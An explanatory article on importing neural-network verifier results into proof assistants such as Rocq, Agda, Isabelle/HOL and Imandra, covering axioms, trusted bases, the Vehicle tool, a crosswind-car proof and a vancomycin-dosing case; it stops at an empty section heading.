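# Using neural-network verification results in machine-checked proofs

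## What proof assistants and neural-network verifiers each guarantee

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of the mathematical proofs people write in it. A neural-network verifier is a program that determines whether a trained network has a stated property. A proof about a machine that contains a neural network, such as a drone or a medical device, usually requires both. Proof assistants work well for proving claims about physics and about all future time, but poorly for reasoning about thousands of learned weights, which verifiers are designed to handle.

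Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of this sort in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*: a car that steers itself through a crosswind never leaves the road. If such a theorem were written in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), the kernel, the small component that checks proofs, could accept it even though one step, about the neural network's outputs, was proved by a separate verifier. Users often add the verifier's result to the assistant as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. The theorem then depends on both the kernel and the verifier, and the reasons for trusting one do not carry over to the other.

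### Proof terms, kernels and axioms

Mahboubi (2016) describes proof assistants as software that gives users a formal language for mathematical objects, their properties and candidate proofs. In Rocq, Agda and Lean, a proof is itself an expression in that language. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Logicians call such an expression a proof term. Checking the proof means checking that the term has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function returns a number where the program needs one.

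Finding a proof term can be arbitrarily hard, and no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. But as Barendregt and Wiedijk point out in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, an algorithm can always check whether a given candidate is a proof of a given statement. Users can therefore search for a proof with any automation, even if it is buggy, because the kernel checks only the finished term. A bug in the search can waste time, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Isabelle/HOL and its relatives achieve the same result without having to store a term. They represent theorems as a protected data type whose values only the kernel's own functions can create.

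Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small program can check its proofs independently. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system of 1968 started the field. A formal proof may run to several megabytes, but the rules of logic are few, so the program that checks each step against them can be short enough for a logician to read through. Anyone who still has doubts can write a second checker and run it on the same proof. The amount of code that users must trust therefore doesn't depend on how long the proof is or where it came from.

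Rocq's kernel settles certain equations by calculation, without a chain of logical steps, so a proof of some fact about 4 also counts as a proof of the same fact about 2 + 2. Barendregt calls this the Poincaré principle. The kernel must therefore contain a small evaluator as well as the logical rules, which makes the demand for a simple kernel harder to meet. Barendregt and Wiedijk accept this on the grounds that the basic steps of computation are themselves simple.

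When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions, rules and axioms in force. Pollack (1997) points out in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* that such a proof is a derivation in a given formal system, and that derivability is not truth. If the definitions describe the car badly, the theorem is still validly proved but may not hold for the real car.

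To add an axiom, the user declares a name and a statement. The kernel checks that the statement is well formed and from then on treats the name as if it were a proof of the statement. Because the name has no proof term, there is nothing to inspect, and a second, independent checker would accept it in the same way. The de Bruijn criterion therefore gives no protection here. The user has proved only that the car stays on the road if the axiom is true.

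A bad axiom can cause two problems. If it contradicts the existing definitions, every statement becomes provable, including 0 = 1. If it is consistent with them but false of the network in the car, the proof remains valid but describes some other network. The second problem is more worrying for an imported verifier result, because further proofs in the assistant may never expose it.

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be correct for the final theorem to be true of the real system. Without imported results, it contains the kernel, the compiler and hardware the kernel depends on, and the mathematical model of the car and the wind. Importing the verifier's result as an axiom adds the verifier and all the software it runs on.

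### What a verifier decides

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the kind of network that verifiers most often handle. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant. Except in the output layer, it then applies the function max(x, 0), known as ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. The network is therefore a set of linear equations plus one max(x, 0) for each hidden node. A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive and *inactive* otherwise. Fixing which ReLUs are active leaves only linear equations.

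Their toy example has two inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden nodes and one output y:

- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = max(b₁, 0)
- b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = max(b₂, 0)
- y = f₂

With inputs 1 and 2, b₁ is −1, and every value after it is 0.

A property of a network f usually pairs a precondition P on the inputs with a postcondition Q on the outputs: for every x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds. As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), verifiers search for a counterexample, an x that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. This search problem is called the *query*. The answer SAT ("satisfiable") means that such an x exists and the property fails, while UNSAT means that none exists and the property holds. Newcomers tend to expect the reverse. Because the query describes a violation, a user who writes directly in VNN-LIB, the standard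 query format, has to negate the property by hand.

An example query for the toy network is whether any input with 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 gives 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. One way to settle it starts by dropping the two max(x, 0) constraints and giving the rest to a linear-programming solver, a standard tool for linear equations with bounds. One solution to the remaining constraints is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, b₁ = 1, f₁ = 0, b₂ = 0 and y = f₂ = 0.25. The network could not produce these values, since f₁ should be 1, so the search has to divide into cases. If the first ReLU is inactive, then b₁ ≤ 0, but the input bounds force b₁ ≥ 1. If it is active, then f₁ ≥ 1 and b₂ ≤ −2, so the second ReLU must be inactive, which makes y = 0, below the required 0.25. Every case ends in a contradiction, so the answer is UNSAT.

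With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is over a billion for n = 30. Tools use heuristics to avoid most of them, but the worst case remains hard because the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with simple bounds on inputs and outputs.

A SAT answer is much easier for an outsider to confirm than a bare UNSAT. SAT comes with an input, so anyone can run the network on it and check the output. A bare UNSAT includes no evidence to check. The verifier may have searched millions of cases to reach it, and a bug could have made it wrongly rule out any of them.

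The rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, reflect the asymmetry. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but that the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers re-run. An UNSAT answer therefore stands unless a rival tool finds a valid counterexample. This rule is sensible for a contest, but it makes points for UNSAT weak evidence that the answer was right.

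Even a counterexample, the easier result to check, can depend on rounding. Computers evaluate networks in floating-point arithmetic, so an input close to the boundary of the property can violate it in one program and satisfy it in another. The 2026 rules set one version of ONNX Runtime as the reference. A counterexample whose output misses the required region by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earns its points, but it does not count against a competing verifier's UNSAT result.

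### Soundness, completeness and the current tools

A verifier is *sound* if it returns UNSAT only when no counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, with enough time and memory, it settles every query without returning "unknown". Unsoundness is more dangerous than incompleteness when a verifier's answers are imported into a proof, because a wrong UNSAT answer becomes a false axiom. Incompleteness only leads to a failed attempt and perhaps some retraining of the network.

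Verifiers differ mainly in how they reason about infinitely many inputs at once:

- *Linear programming with case splits* is the method of the toy example. Marabou is the tool most closely associated with it.
- *Bound propagation* pushes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, and splits cases when the bounds come out too loose. α,β-CROWN works this way, mostly on graphics processors, and came first in VNN-COMP 2026.
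- *Abstract interpretation* encloses all the values a layer can take in a simple shape and computes with the shape. If the final shape avoids the forbidden outputs, the property holds; if it touches them, the result is inconclusive. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives AI2 as the example.

These categories of verifier overlap. Daggitt and colleagues note that abstract interpretation gives up completeness to reach larger networks, and that recent variants restore it by adding case splits. α,β-CROWN switches to a form of integer programming on smaller networks. The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) counts eight teams, while the 2026 table lists thirteen tools, with Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT directly behind the winner. Marabou is not in that table,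 but it matters for machine-checked proofs because Isac and colleagues extended it to produce evidence for its UNSAT answers.

Soundness in this sense is a property of an algorithm on paper, but the axiom comes from a program that implements it. α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch and CUDA, uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, and needs the commercial optimiser Gurobi for some benchmarks. A theorem that imports one of its answers can have all of that in its trusted base, in addition to the proof assistant's kernel, which one logician can read. Komendantskaya warns that even complete verifiers are prone to bugs and numerical imprecision that can compromise their soundness.

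### Believing, checking, or doing it all inside

Mathematicians had the same problem earlier with computer algebra systems such as Maple. In *Certified Computer Algebra on top of an Interactive Theorem Prover*, Kaliszyk and Wiedijk had Maple evaluate the integral of e^(−(x−1)²)/√x from 0 to infinity in two ways. Finding a formula and then evaluating it numerically gave about 0.412, while direct numerical integration gave about 1.974. They also note that some links between provers and algebra systems accept the algebra system's output as an axiom. A user who imported both values through such a link would have an inconsistent theory and could prove any statement.

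*Mixing Computations and Proofs* describes three ways to handle computation in a proof, using names that Beeson credits to Barendregt's work with Erik Barendsen. A *believer* accepts an outside program's result without checking it. A *sceptic* accepts the result only after the prover has checked it. The *autarkic* (self-sufficient) approach does the entire computation inside the prover. In a halfway form of belief, the prover tags each theorem with the outside program it depends on, which records the dependence but doesn't make the result more likely to be true.

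*A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple* (Harrison and Théry, 1998) describes the classic case of checking, a link between Maple and the HOL prover. The method separates finding a solution from checking it, which suits integration because finding an integral takes ingenuity and differentiating the answer takes almost none. As Beeson recounts, Harrison and Théry obtained the integral of sin³x from Maple and had HOL differentiate it. One correct answer is (cos³x)/3 − cos x, whose derivative is sin x − cos²x · sin x, and this equals sin³x because 1 − cos²x = sin²x. That last simplification was the fiddly part of the real experiment, because HOL had to prove a trigonometric identity, and they used Maple again to help. The final theorem does not depend on Maple being right, because a wrong integral would have failed the check.

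Beeson distinguishes two kinds of checking that the word "sceptic" covers. The prover can retrace the computation step by step, or it can test a *witness*, a piece of data that confirms the result regardless of how the result was computed. For example, a divisor other than 1 and the number itself is a witness that a large number is not prime.

In the autarkic approach, people write the algorithm in the prover's own language, prove it correct there, and run it. This is called *reflection*. Georges Gonthier famously used it to prove the four-colour theorem in Coq. One lemma in that proof covers more than 20 million cases, and proving it takes two logical steps and an hour of computing. Beeson notes that provers often translate such algorithms into ordinary compiled code for speed, so users must again trust the translator, the compiler and the operating system. He calls this "a minor scandal",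 though he grants that these are simpler and better tested than a particular mathematical algorithm.

Accepting a verifier's UNSAT as an axiom in Rocq is belief in this sense. The autarkic alternative is to prove the whole verifier correct, which Komendantskaya, citing work on Marabou, reports is close to infeasible for a complex library that spans several platforms. The remaining option is to check each UNSAT answer using a *certificate*, data that the verifier emits with the answer so that a simpler program can confirm it. The analogy with integrals is weaker here. Because the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, a SAT answer always has a short witness. If every UNSAT answer had one too, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. A certificate may therefore, in bad cases, need an entry for every dead end in the search.

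## Dividing a system proof into a network property and the rest

The usual plan is to keep the network's weights out of the proof assistant and to prove there only that the rest of the machine is safe if the network behaves in a certain way. Daggitt and colleagues write the whole system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is the physical world in which the software acts. The goal is Φ(W(S(N))), where Φ is a safety property such as staying on the road. They pick a property ψ that concerns the network alone and split the goal in two:

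- ψ(N): the network in the machine has the property.
- For every f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))): any function with the property, put in the network's place, makes the system safe.

A verifier proves the first statement, and a proof assistant proves the second. Substituting N for f in the second statement and applying the first gives Φ(W(S(N))). This step takes one line of logic, provided ψ(N) is available in the proof assistant in some form, usually as an axiom.

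Because the second statement covers every f that satisfies ψ, its proof doesn't mention the network's weights. Inside the proof assistant, f is just a function from sensor readings to a command, so the proof is equally long for 20 nodes and for 20,000. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, used a controller of over 20,000 nodes, whereas recent work in Coq had managed 10 or 20. If engineers retrain the network, they must prove ψ(N) again, but the proof of the second statement remains valid. However, that statement must hold even for the worst function that satisfies ψ, which may behave much worse than the network in the car.

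### Why a bounded number of steps is not enough

The main automated alternative analyses the network and its surroundings together. A reachability tool starts from the set of possible initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats the process from that set. This has the advantage of needing no ψ and no human insight. But the guarantee ends with the last step computed, and Daggitt and colleagues put the usual limit at a few hundred steps. In *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) also criticises the speed of this approach, which drops quickly as the number of steps or the complexity of the system grows. A bounded guarantee is a poor fit for a cruise control, whose safety should not depend on the length of the trip.

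This method is poorly suited to the car in the cross-wind. The wind speed can shift by 1 at every step with no overall limit, so after n steps it may be anything from −n to n, and the car's sideways velocity has to grow to match. The set of reachable states therefore keeps expanding. A proof for all time needs some quantity that stays within fixed limits while the wind speed and the car's velocity grow without bound.

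### The car in full

The problem comes from Boyer, Green and Moore, who published it in 1990 with whole-number units and a conventional controller that received only the sign of the car's position. The version with a network has a noisy sensor that reports the position itself. The state consists of the wind speed w, the position p across the road, the sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s. All four start at zero. With a prime marking the new value, each step goes as follows:

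- w′ = w + d, where the wind shift d is between −1 and 1
- p′ = p + v + w′
- s′ = p′ + e′, where the sensor error e′ is between −0.25 and 0.25
- v′ = v + controller(s′, s)

The road is the region |p| ≤ 3, and the theorem is that p stays in it after any number of steps. The property of the network is much more local. Write x₀ for the current reading and x₁ for the previous one. Then ψ is:

> if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

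The car seems to have moved by x₀ − x₁ during the last step, so if nothing changes, its next position will be about x₀ + (x₀ − x₁), or 2x₀ − x₁. The controller should change the velocity by the negative of this predicted position. ψ allows an error η of magnitude less than 1.25, so controller(x₀, x₁) = −2x₀ + x₁ + η.

The sum p + v + w stays within limits. It is where the car would be after the next step if the wind held steady. Suppose that this sum is between −2 and 2, and that the latest reading s is between −3.25 and 3.25 and equals p + e, where e is the old sensor error. Both assumptions hold at the start, where everything is zero. It remains to show that they still hold after one step.

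1. The new position is p′ = (p + v + w) + d. The sum is below 2 in size and the shift is at most 1, so |p′| < 3 and the car is on the road.
2. The new reading is p′ + e′, so |s′| < 3.25. Both readings are now in the region that ψ covers, and |η| < 1.25.
3. The new sum is p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + v + w′ + controller(s′, s). Since v + w′ = p′ − p, this equals 2p′ − p − 2s′ + s + η.
4. Replace s′ by p′ + e′ and s by p + e. The positions cancel, which leaves −2e′ + e + η.

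The size of the new sum is therefore below 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2, so the same assumptions hold at the next step. By induction, the car never leaves the road. Wind and velocity do not appear in this bound, so the proof holds even though they can grow without limit.

The same quantity is central to the original problem. In a worked version for its own proof assistant, Imandra lists 13 "good states", each pairing a position with a value of wind plus velocity, and proves that one step from a good state always leads to a good state. In all 13, the sum of position, wind and velocity is between −2 and 2.

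The example is an easy test for a network. The formula −2x₀ + x₁ satisfies ψ with zero error, and the 2022 *Vehicle* paper concedes that its network is "complete overkill". The example is useful for showing how a system proof divides into a network property and the rest, because the problem is small enough to check by hand.

### No slack in the constants

None of the constants in the argument has any slack. If the controller could miss by 1.25 + ε, the sum could reach 2 + ε, the next position 3 + ε and the next reading 3.25 + ε, which is outside the region the verifier examined. ψ does not limit the controller's output there, so the induction fails.

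One might hope that a cleverer proof would recover some room, but it can't. Take a controller that always misses by 1.3, that is, −2x₀ + x₁ + 1.3, and let the sensor err by its full amount in one direction and then in the other:

| Step | Wind shift | Position | Sensor error | Reading | Controller output | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
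| 3 | +1 | 3.05 | | | | |

One permitted gust puts the car off the road at the third step. With a constant miss of exactly 1.25, the same sequence ends at 3.00, on the edge of the road. Replacing 1.25 with 1.3 therefore makes the statement "for every f, ψ(f) implies the car is safe" false, so no proof assistant will accept a proof of it.

A slightly weaker bound would be less damaging if the verifier also checked a slightly larger region. If the miss is below 1.25 + ε for all readings within 3.25 + ε, the induction still works for a road that is wider by ε on each side. But if the region stays the same, a verifier that is wrong by even a rounding error at 1.25 has, strictly, proved nothing about this car. Anyone with a real network should therefore ask for a tighter bound than the proof needs.

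### Finding ψ

The number 1.25 comes from working backwards through the induction. Write R for the distance from the centre to the edge of the road, D for the largest wind shift and E for the largest sensor error. The position must end up within R and the wind can add D, so the sum before the gust must be within R − D. Sensor errors can contribute 3E to that sum, which leaves a bound of R − D − 3E on the controller's part, here 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25. The bound on the readings is R + E, or 3.25. In a proof assistant, this derivation is almost automatic. The user starts the induction with f unknown, simplifies, and gets stuck at a goal about f, which is a first draft of ψ.

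By the formula, ψ becomes stricter as the sensor error grows. Raising the error from 0.25 to 0.3 cuts the controller's allowance from 1.25 to 1.1. At an error of two thirds, the allowance is zero and no network satisfies ψ. A controller with a longer memory might still keep the car on the road at that error, but this could not be proved with this ψ and this induction.

If ψ is too weak, as with the bound of 1.3, the system proof fails in the proof assistant, so users at least find out about the mistake. Shrinking the region that ψ covers has the same effect. If ψ covered only readings within 3, a car at 2.9 with a sensor error of 0.2 could produce a reading of 3.1, and ψ would not limit what the controller does there.

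When ψ is too strong, the symbolic proof becomes easy but the verifier returns SAT. If ψ requires a miss below 0.1, for example, the counterexample is a pair of readings at which the network misses by 0.1 or more, which is no evidence that the car would leave the road. Even a counterexample to the correct ψ may be a pair of readings that this car never produces. The user can retrain the network or, if a weaker ψ would still suffice for the symbolic proof, relax ψ and redo that proof. Retraining is common because networks often fail to learn the required property from data alone. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that turns ψ into a training penalty. The penalty pushes the network towards satisfying ψ but does not guarantee that it will, so the user still has to run the verifier afterwards.

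ψ must also have a form that some verifier accepts. The one for the car mixes inputs and outputs in a single inequality, and the 2022 paper chose Marabou partly because tools based on abstract interpretation could not handle that.

The second case study in Daggitt and colleagues meets both demands. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from five facts about the patient, including the current concentration of the drug, and the concentration must never exceed a limit. Daggitt and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of doses, assuming that each dose passes its peak before the next is given. After a new dose, the contribution of the old doses can then only fall, so it is at most its value at the moment of dosing. The new dose contributes at most its peak. The proof therefore requires the network to satisfy *current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ limit*, which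 is ψ.

This ψ had to be adapted for the verifier. The peak involves exponentials at a time that may be irrational, so they gave the verifier fractions slightly above and below the true values and proved in Rocq that the fractions are valid bounds. Marabou also has trouble with strict inequalities, and the violation of a "≤" is a strict ">". In the Rocq file printed in their appendix, ψ has become two conditions: for concentrations up to 99% of the limit, the total must be strictly below the limit, and in the last 1%, the dose must be below 0.001. They state that the unadapted properties are sufficient for the main theorem. The adapted ones, as printed, are not quite sufficient, because at a concentration of exactly the limit they still permit a tiny dose, which could take the total over by about 0.00004 on a limit of 30. That excess is medically negligible, but the proof must hold "for every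 f", with no exception for small amounts, so the ψ adapted for Marabou is too weak for the Rocq proof. A marginally lower limit in the verifier's version would close the gap.

### Joining the halves on paper

Daggitt and colleagues know of one precursor to this approach. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a *control envelope*, a rule that allows a range of actions in each state without choosing among them. An envelope for cruise control might always allow full braking but allow acceleration only when the car in front is far enough away. Control theorists have already used the prover KeYmaera X to prove many envelopes safe for all time in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous physical processes.

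Their method then generates ψ largely automatically. An existing technique, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a *controller monitor*, a formula that is true of exactly the actions the envelope allows. The safety proof also supplies an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach under the envelope. ψ is "if the invariant holds, the network's action satisfies the monitor". The verifier's query is the negation of ψ, "the invariant holds and the monitor fails". Their soundness theorem is that if a sound verifier returns UNSAT for this query, the safety proof for the envelope carries over to the system with the network in it. Restricting ψ to the invariant matters in practice because the network doesn't need to behave well in states where the cars have already crashed. The ψ for the crosswind car follows the same pattern, and its envelope is a band of width 2.5 around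 x₁ − 2x₀.

A ψ derived from physics tends to contain products and squares of variables, while most verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool that breaks nonlinear queries into linear ones and filters out false alarms. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while their tool produced about 19,000.

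The collision-avoidance system has a separate case for each previous instruction to the pilot. With the other aircraft in level flight, verification found two of the eight cases safe and six unsafe. In one unsafe case, the network tells the pilot to climb and then reverses the instruction, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later, so an over-strict ψ alone does not explain the failures. The group also trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. Its average performance in tests was very good, but it was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

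No single program held both halves of the proof. KeYmaera X checked one, a separate verifier produced the other, and the theorem that connects them is in a paper. A person has to check that the formula the verifier refuted is the negation of the ψ in the safety proof, and the two can look different. The network for the crosswind car takes readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1. In the queries that Daggitt shows, the bound of 3.25 becomes 0.90625, and the one inequality in ψ becomes two, one for a miss on each side: 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75 and 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25, where y is the network's output. Undoing the scaling gives limits of −1.25 and 1.25, as it should. If somebody had typed 5.52 instead of 5.25, the verifier could have returned UNSAT for a network that reaches 1.5, outside the limit of 1.25, and both halves of the paper proof would have looked the same as before.

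## Importing the verifier's answer into Rocq and other proof assistants

Vehicle is a small specification language with a compiler. The user writes ψ once, in the units of the problem, and the compiler produces both the verifier's queries and the statement of ψ for the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues have connected it to Rocq, Agda, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In all four, the kernel receives the statement of ψ but none of the verifier's reasoning.

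### From one specification to two queries

The car's specification declares only the network's name and type: `@network controller : InputVector -> OutputVector`, where an input is two real numbers and an output is one. It then uses the two bounds in ψ to define a safe input and a safe output. The last line, marked `@property`, is the property that every safe input leads to a safe output.

The Vehicle tutorial chapter *Exporting to Agda* processes this specification with two commands. The user gives `vehicle verify` the specification, the network file `controller.onnx`, the name of the verifier and a folder for the results. The user then gives `vehicle export` that folder and the name of a proof assistant, and the command writes a file that the larger proof can load.

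Before Marabou can run, the compiler has to restate ψ, which is about positions on a road, in terms of the rescaled readings that the network receives. Daggitt and colleagues named this mismatch the *embedding gap* in 2024. In the car's files, a function called `normalise` turns each reading x into (x + 4)/8 before it reaches the network. Write z₀ and z₁ for the rescaled readings and y for the output, so that x = 8z − 4. Then:

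- The lower bound on each input is (−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375, and the upper bound is (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625.
- The controller's miss, y + 2x₀ − x₁, becomes y + 2(8z₀ − 4) − (8z₁ − 4), which simplifies to 16z₀ − 8z₁ + y − 4.
- ψ requires this to lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25, so 16z₀ − 8z₁ + y must lie strictly between 2.75 and 5.25.

All the constraints in a query must hold at once, and verifiers often have no way to express "or", so the compiler writes one query for a miss on each side. Both limit the inputs to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. These are the constraints on the output that Daggitt shows:

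- Query 1: 16z₀ − 8z₁ + y ≤ 2.75
- Query 2: −16z₀ + 8z₁ − y ≤ −5.25

Query 2 is the condition "at least 5.25" with every sign reversed. As a check on the numbers, a controller that output exactly −2x₀ + x₁ would make 16z₀ − 8z₁ + y equal to 4 for every input, halfway between the two limits.

ψ holds only if Marabou returns UNSAT for both queries. A single UNSAT shows that the network never misses too far on one side. If either answer is SAT, Vehicle translates the counterexample back into the terms of the specification, so that network inputs of 0.5 and 0.25 become readings of 0 and −2.

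Vehicle can compile only some properties into queries. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* excludes properties that contain products of quantified variables or mix "for every" with "there exists", such as "for every output, some input produces it". The compiler reports these cases and identifies the part of the specification that causes them.

### The verification cache

Verification can take hours or days, but people who write proofs recheck their files constantly. Vehicle therefore stores the answer in a folder called the *verification cache*. An index file in the folder lists the properties and the location and hash of the specification, the networks and any datasets. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice changing even one weight changes the hash. For each property, the folder also contains the queries and a plan for combining their answers into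 an answer about ψ. After the run, it also contains a file for each property that records whether the property was true or false.

A third command, `vehicle validate`, finds the networks and datasets again, recomputes their hashes and compares them with the index. It doesn't run Marabou. The command fails if somebody has retrained the network and overwritten the file. It also fails if somebody has only moved or renamed the file, which is inconvenient but safe.

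The check protects more against accidents than against tampering. The hashes listed in Vehicle's manual don't cover the result file, so the documented check wouldn't detect a change from "false" to "true" there. Matching hashes are also no evidence that Marabou's answer was right.

The manual also warns that `vehicle verify` loads the network from disk repeatedly and doesn't detect changes to the file while it runs. If a training script overwrites `controller.onnx` between the two queries, Marabou could show that the old network never misses too far on one side and that the new one never misses too far on the other, even if neither satisfies ψ. Users can avoid this by first copying the network to a folder that no other program writes to.

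### An axiom or a validated lemma in Rocq

By default, the exported Rocq file introduces the network and ψ with two declarations:

```
Parameter controller : InputVector -> OutputVector.
Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.
```

The first declaration makes the network *opaque*, meaning Rocq has its name and type but can't evaluate it. The second declares ψ as an axiom. To the kernel, both are names with a type but no definition. The exporter writes full definitions for `safeInput`, `safeOutput` and `normalise`, so users can unfold these and prove things about them. But neither declaration refers to `controller.onnx`. If engineers retrain the network, Rocq will still accept the old axiom and every theorem that uses it.

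Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* describes a second form. If the user supplies the cache when exporting, `safe` becomes a `Lemma`, and the tactic `vehicle_validate` closes it. A tactic is a command that builds a proof, or a step of one, for the kernel to check (Rocq Prover, *Introduction and Contents*). `vehicle_validate` calls `vehicle validate` and accepts the stored answer if the hashes still match. Retraining the network therefore makes the lemma fail the next time Rocq checks the file.

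The link to the cache seems recent. According to the version 0.23.0 edition of Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, Rocq users must check for themselves that the exported file is up to date. Daggitt and colleagues say in their comparison of the four assistants that Rocq has cache integration, but the Rocq files they print still contain plain axioms. Anyone who receives such a proof should check whether it uses the cache or a plain axiom.

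Although `safe` is called a lemma, Rocq cannot have proved it without assuming something about `controller`. `controller` has no definition, so a proof that assumed nothing about it would also apply to every other function of the same type, including one that always outputs 100, for which ψ is false. Vehicle's manual does not specify the proof term that `vehicle_validate` produces, but the term must rely on an assumption, perhaps an axiom in Vehicle's companion library or a gap that Rocq records as admitted.

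If the tactic assumes ψ for this one network, the lemma has the same logical standing as the plain axiom, but with a check on the file. A general axiom that lets the tactic close any goal would be much more dangerous, because a user could apply it directly to prove anything. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command lists the assumptions a theorem depends on, so running it on `safe` should show which kind a given version uses. For the plain export, the list includes `safe` itself and `controller`. For the validated lemma, it should include some assumption beyond `controller` and the usual axioms of the mathematical libraries, and the absence of one would indicate a problem.

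Another Rocq plugin, SMTCoq, also calls an outside solver. *Verifying Synchronous Dataflow Programs with SMTCoq* (RocqPL 2026) describes how the plugin sends a formula to the solver and then rebuilds a proof of its validity as a Rocq term, which the kernel can check. A call to `vehicle_validate` may look much the same in a proof script, but it only looks up an earlier answer.

### Agda, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra

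Agda's version of the tactic is a macro called `checkSpecification`, which also runs `vehicle validate`. The generated file has to turn on an option that lets Agda run external programs. Agda saves the results of earlier checks, so it calls the macro only when it first checks the generated file or when that file's text changes. Overwriting `controller.onnx` doesn't change that text, so within one session a user can retrain the network and still see Agda accept a theorem that relies on the old one. Vehicle's manual points to a proposed fix in Agda itself.

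The Agda export also replaces real numbers with fractions, because Agda's standard library has no standard representation of the reals. Daggitt and colleagues consider this sound as long as the network contains no functions such as tanh, which can turn a fraction into an irrational number.

The Isabelle/HOL export puts ψ in a *locale*, a named context with its own fixed objects and assumptions. The locale fixes a function called `controller` and assumes that it satisfies ψ. Theorems proved inside the locale depend on that assumption, so ψ never becomes a global axiom. If someone later supplies a concrete function and a proof that it satisfies ψ, Isabelle can turn all of the locale's theorems into theorems about that function. Daggitt and colleagues suggest using this to import proofs from verifiers in the future. The Isabelle export currently has no link to the cache, so users have to notice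 for themselves when the network changes.

Imandra is an industrial prover used mainly in finance, and all its definitions are executable programs. Like the default Rocq export, the Imandra export treats the network as an opaque function and ψ as an axiom, and it has no link to the cache.

Daggitt and colleagues also report the number of lines of code behind each export:

| Assistant | Form of ψ | Link to the cache | Tensor library | Other code in the assistant | Haskell code in Vehicle |
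|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Proof supplied by a macro | Yes | 192 | 204 | 772 |
| Rocq | Axiom, or lemma closed by a tactic | Yes, for the lemma | 939 | 219 | 720 |
| Isabelle/HOL | Assumption of a locale | No | 783 | 178 | 981 |
| Imandra | Axiom | No | 1,055 | 684 | 862 |

Isabelle already had a library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks take as input and produce as output, but the other three assistants needed new ones. Even so, adding an assistant takes little work compared with building the rest of Vehicle, whose connections to training and verification tools take up 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python.

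### Stating ψ as a hypothesis

Rocq users can get the main benefit of a locale by making ψ a premise of the theorem. For the car, the statement would look roughly like this:

```
Theorem stays_on_road :
  forall f, psi f -> forall steps, valid steps -> on_road f steps.
```

This is the second half of the divided proof, written in Rocq. It needs no axiom about the network and no opaque `controller`, and the kernel checks all of it. Daggitt and colleagues state their vancomycin theorem this way, with the condition on each new dose as its premise.

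A second, short file can then apply the theorem to `controller`, using the exported `safe` as evidence for the premise. Only this corollary depends on the verifier. Retraining the network affects the short file but not the long proof, and reviewers can quickly see where the imported answer is used.

Using a premise doesn't make the real car any safer, since someone still has to believe that its network satisfies ψ. If the premise is so strong that no function satisfies ψ, the theorem is true but applies to no network. For the car, a user can rule this out by proving in Rocq that −2x₀ + x₁ satisfies ψ. For vancomycin, Marabou confirmed that a network trained by Daggitt and colleagues, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, had the required properties.

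With this arrangement, the kernel must also compare the ψ that the theorem needs with the ψ that the verifier proved. The vancomycin files, as printed, would fail that comparison. When the concentration is exactly at the limit, the theorem's premise allows only a dose of zero, but the files permit a tiny dose and also contain an axiom that every dose is greater than zero. No network can satisfy both the premise and the axiom, so nobody could complete the corollary in Rocq without changing one of them.

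### Keeping the network outside the assistant

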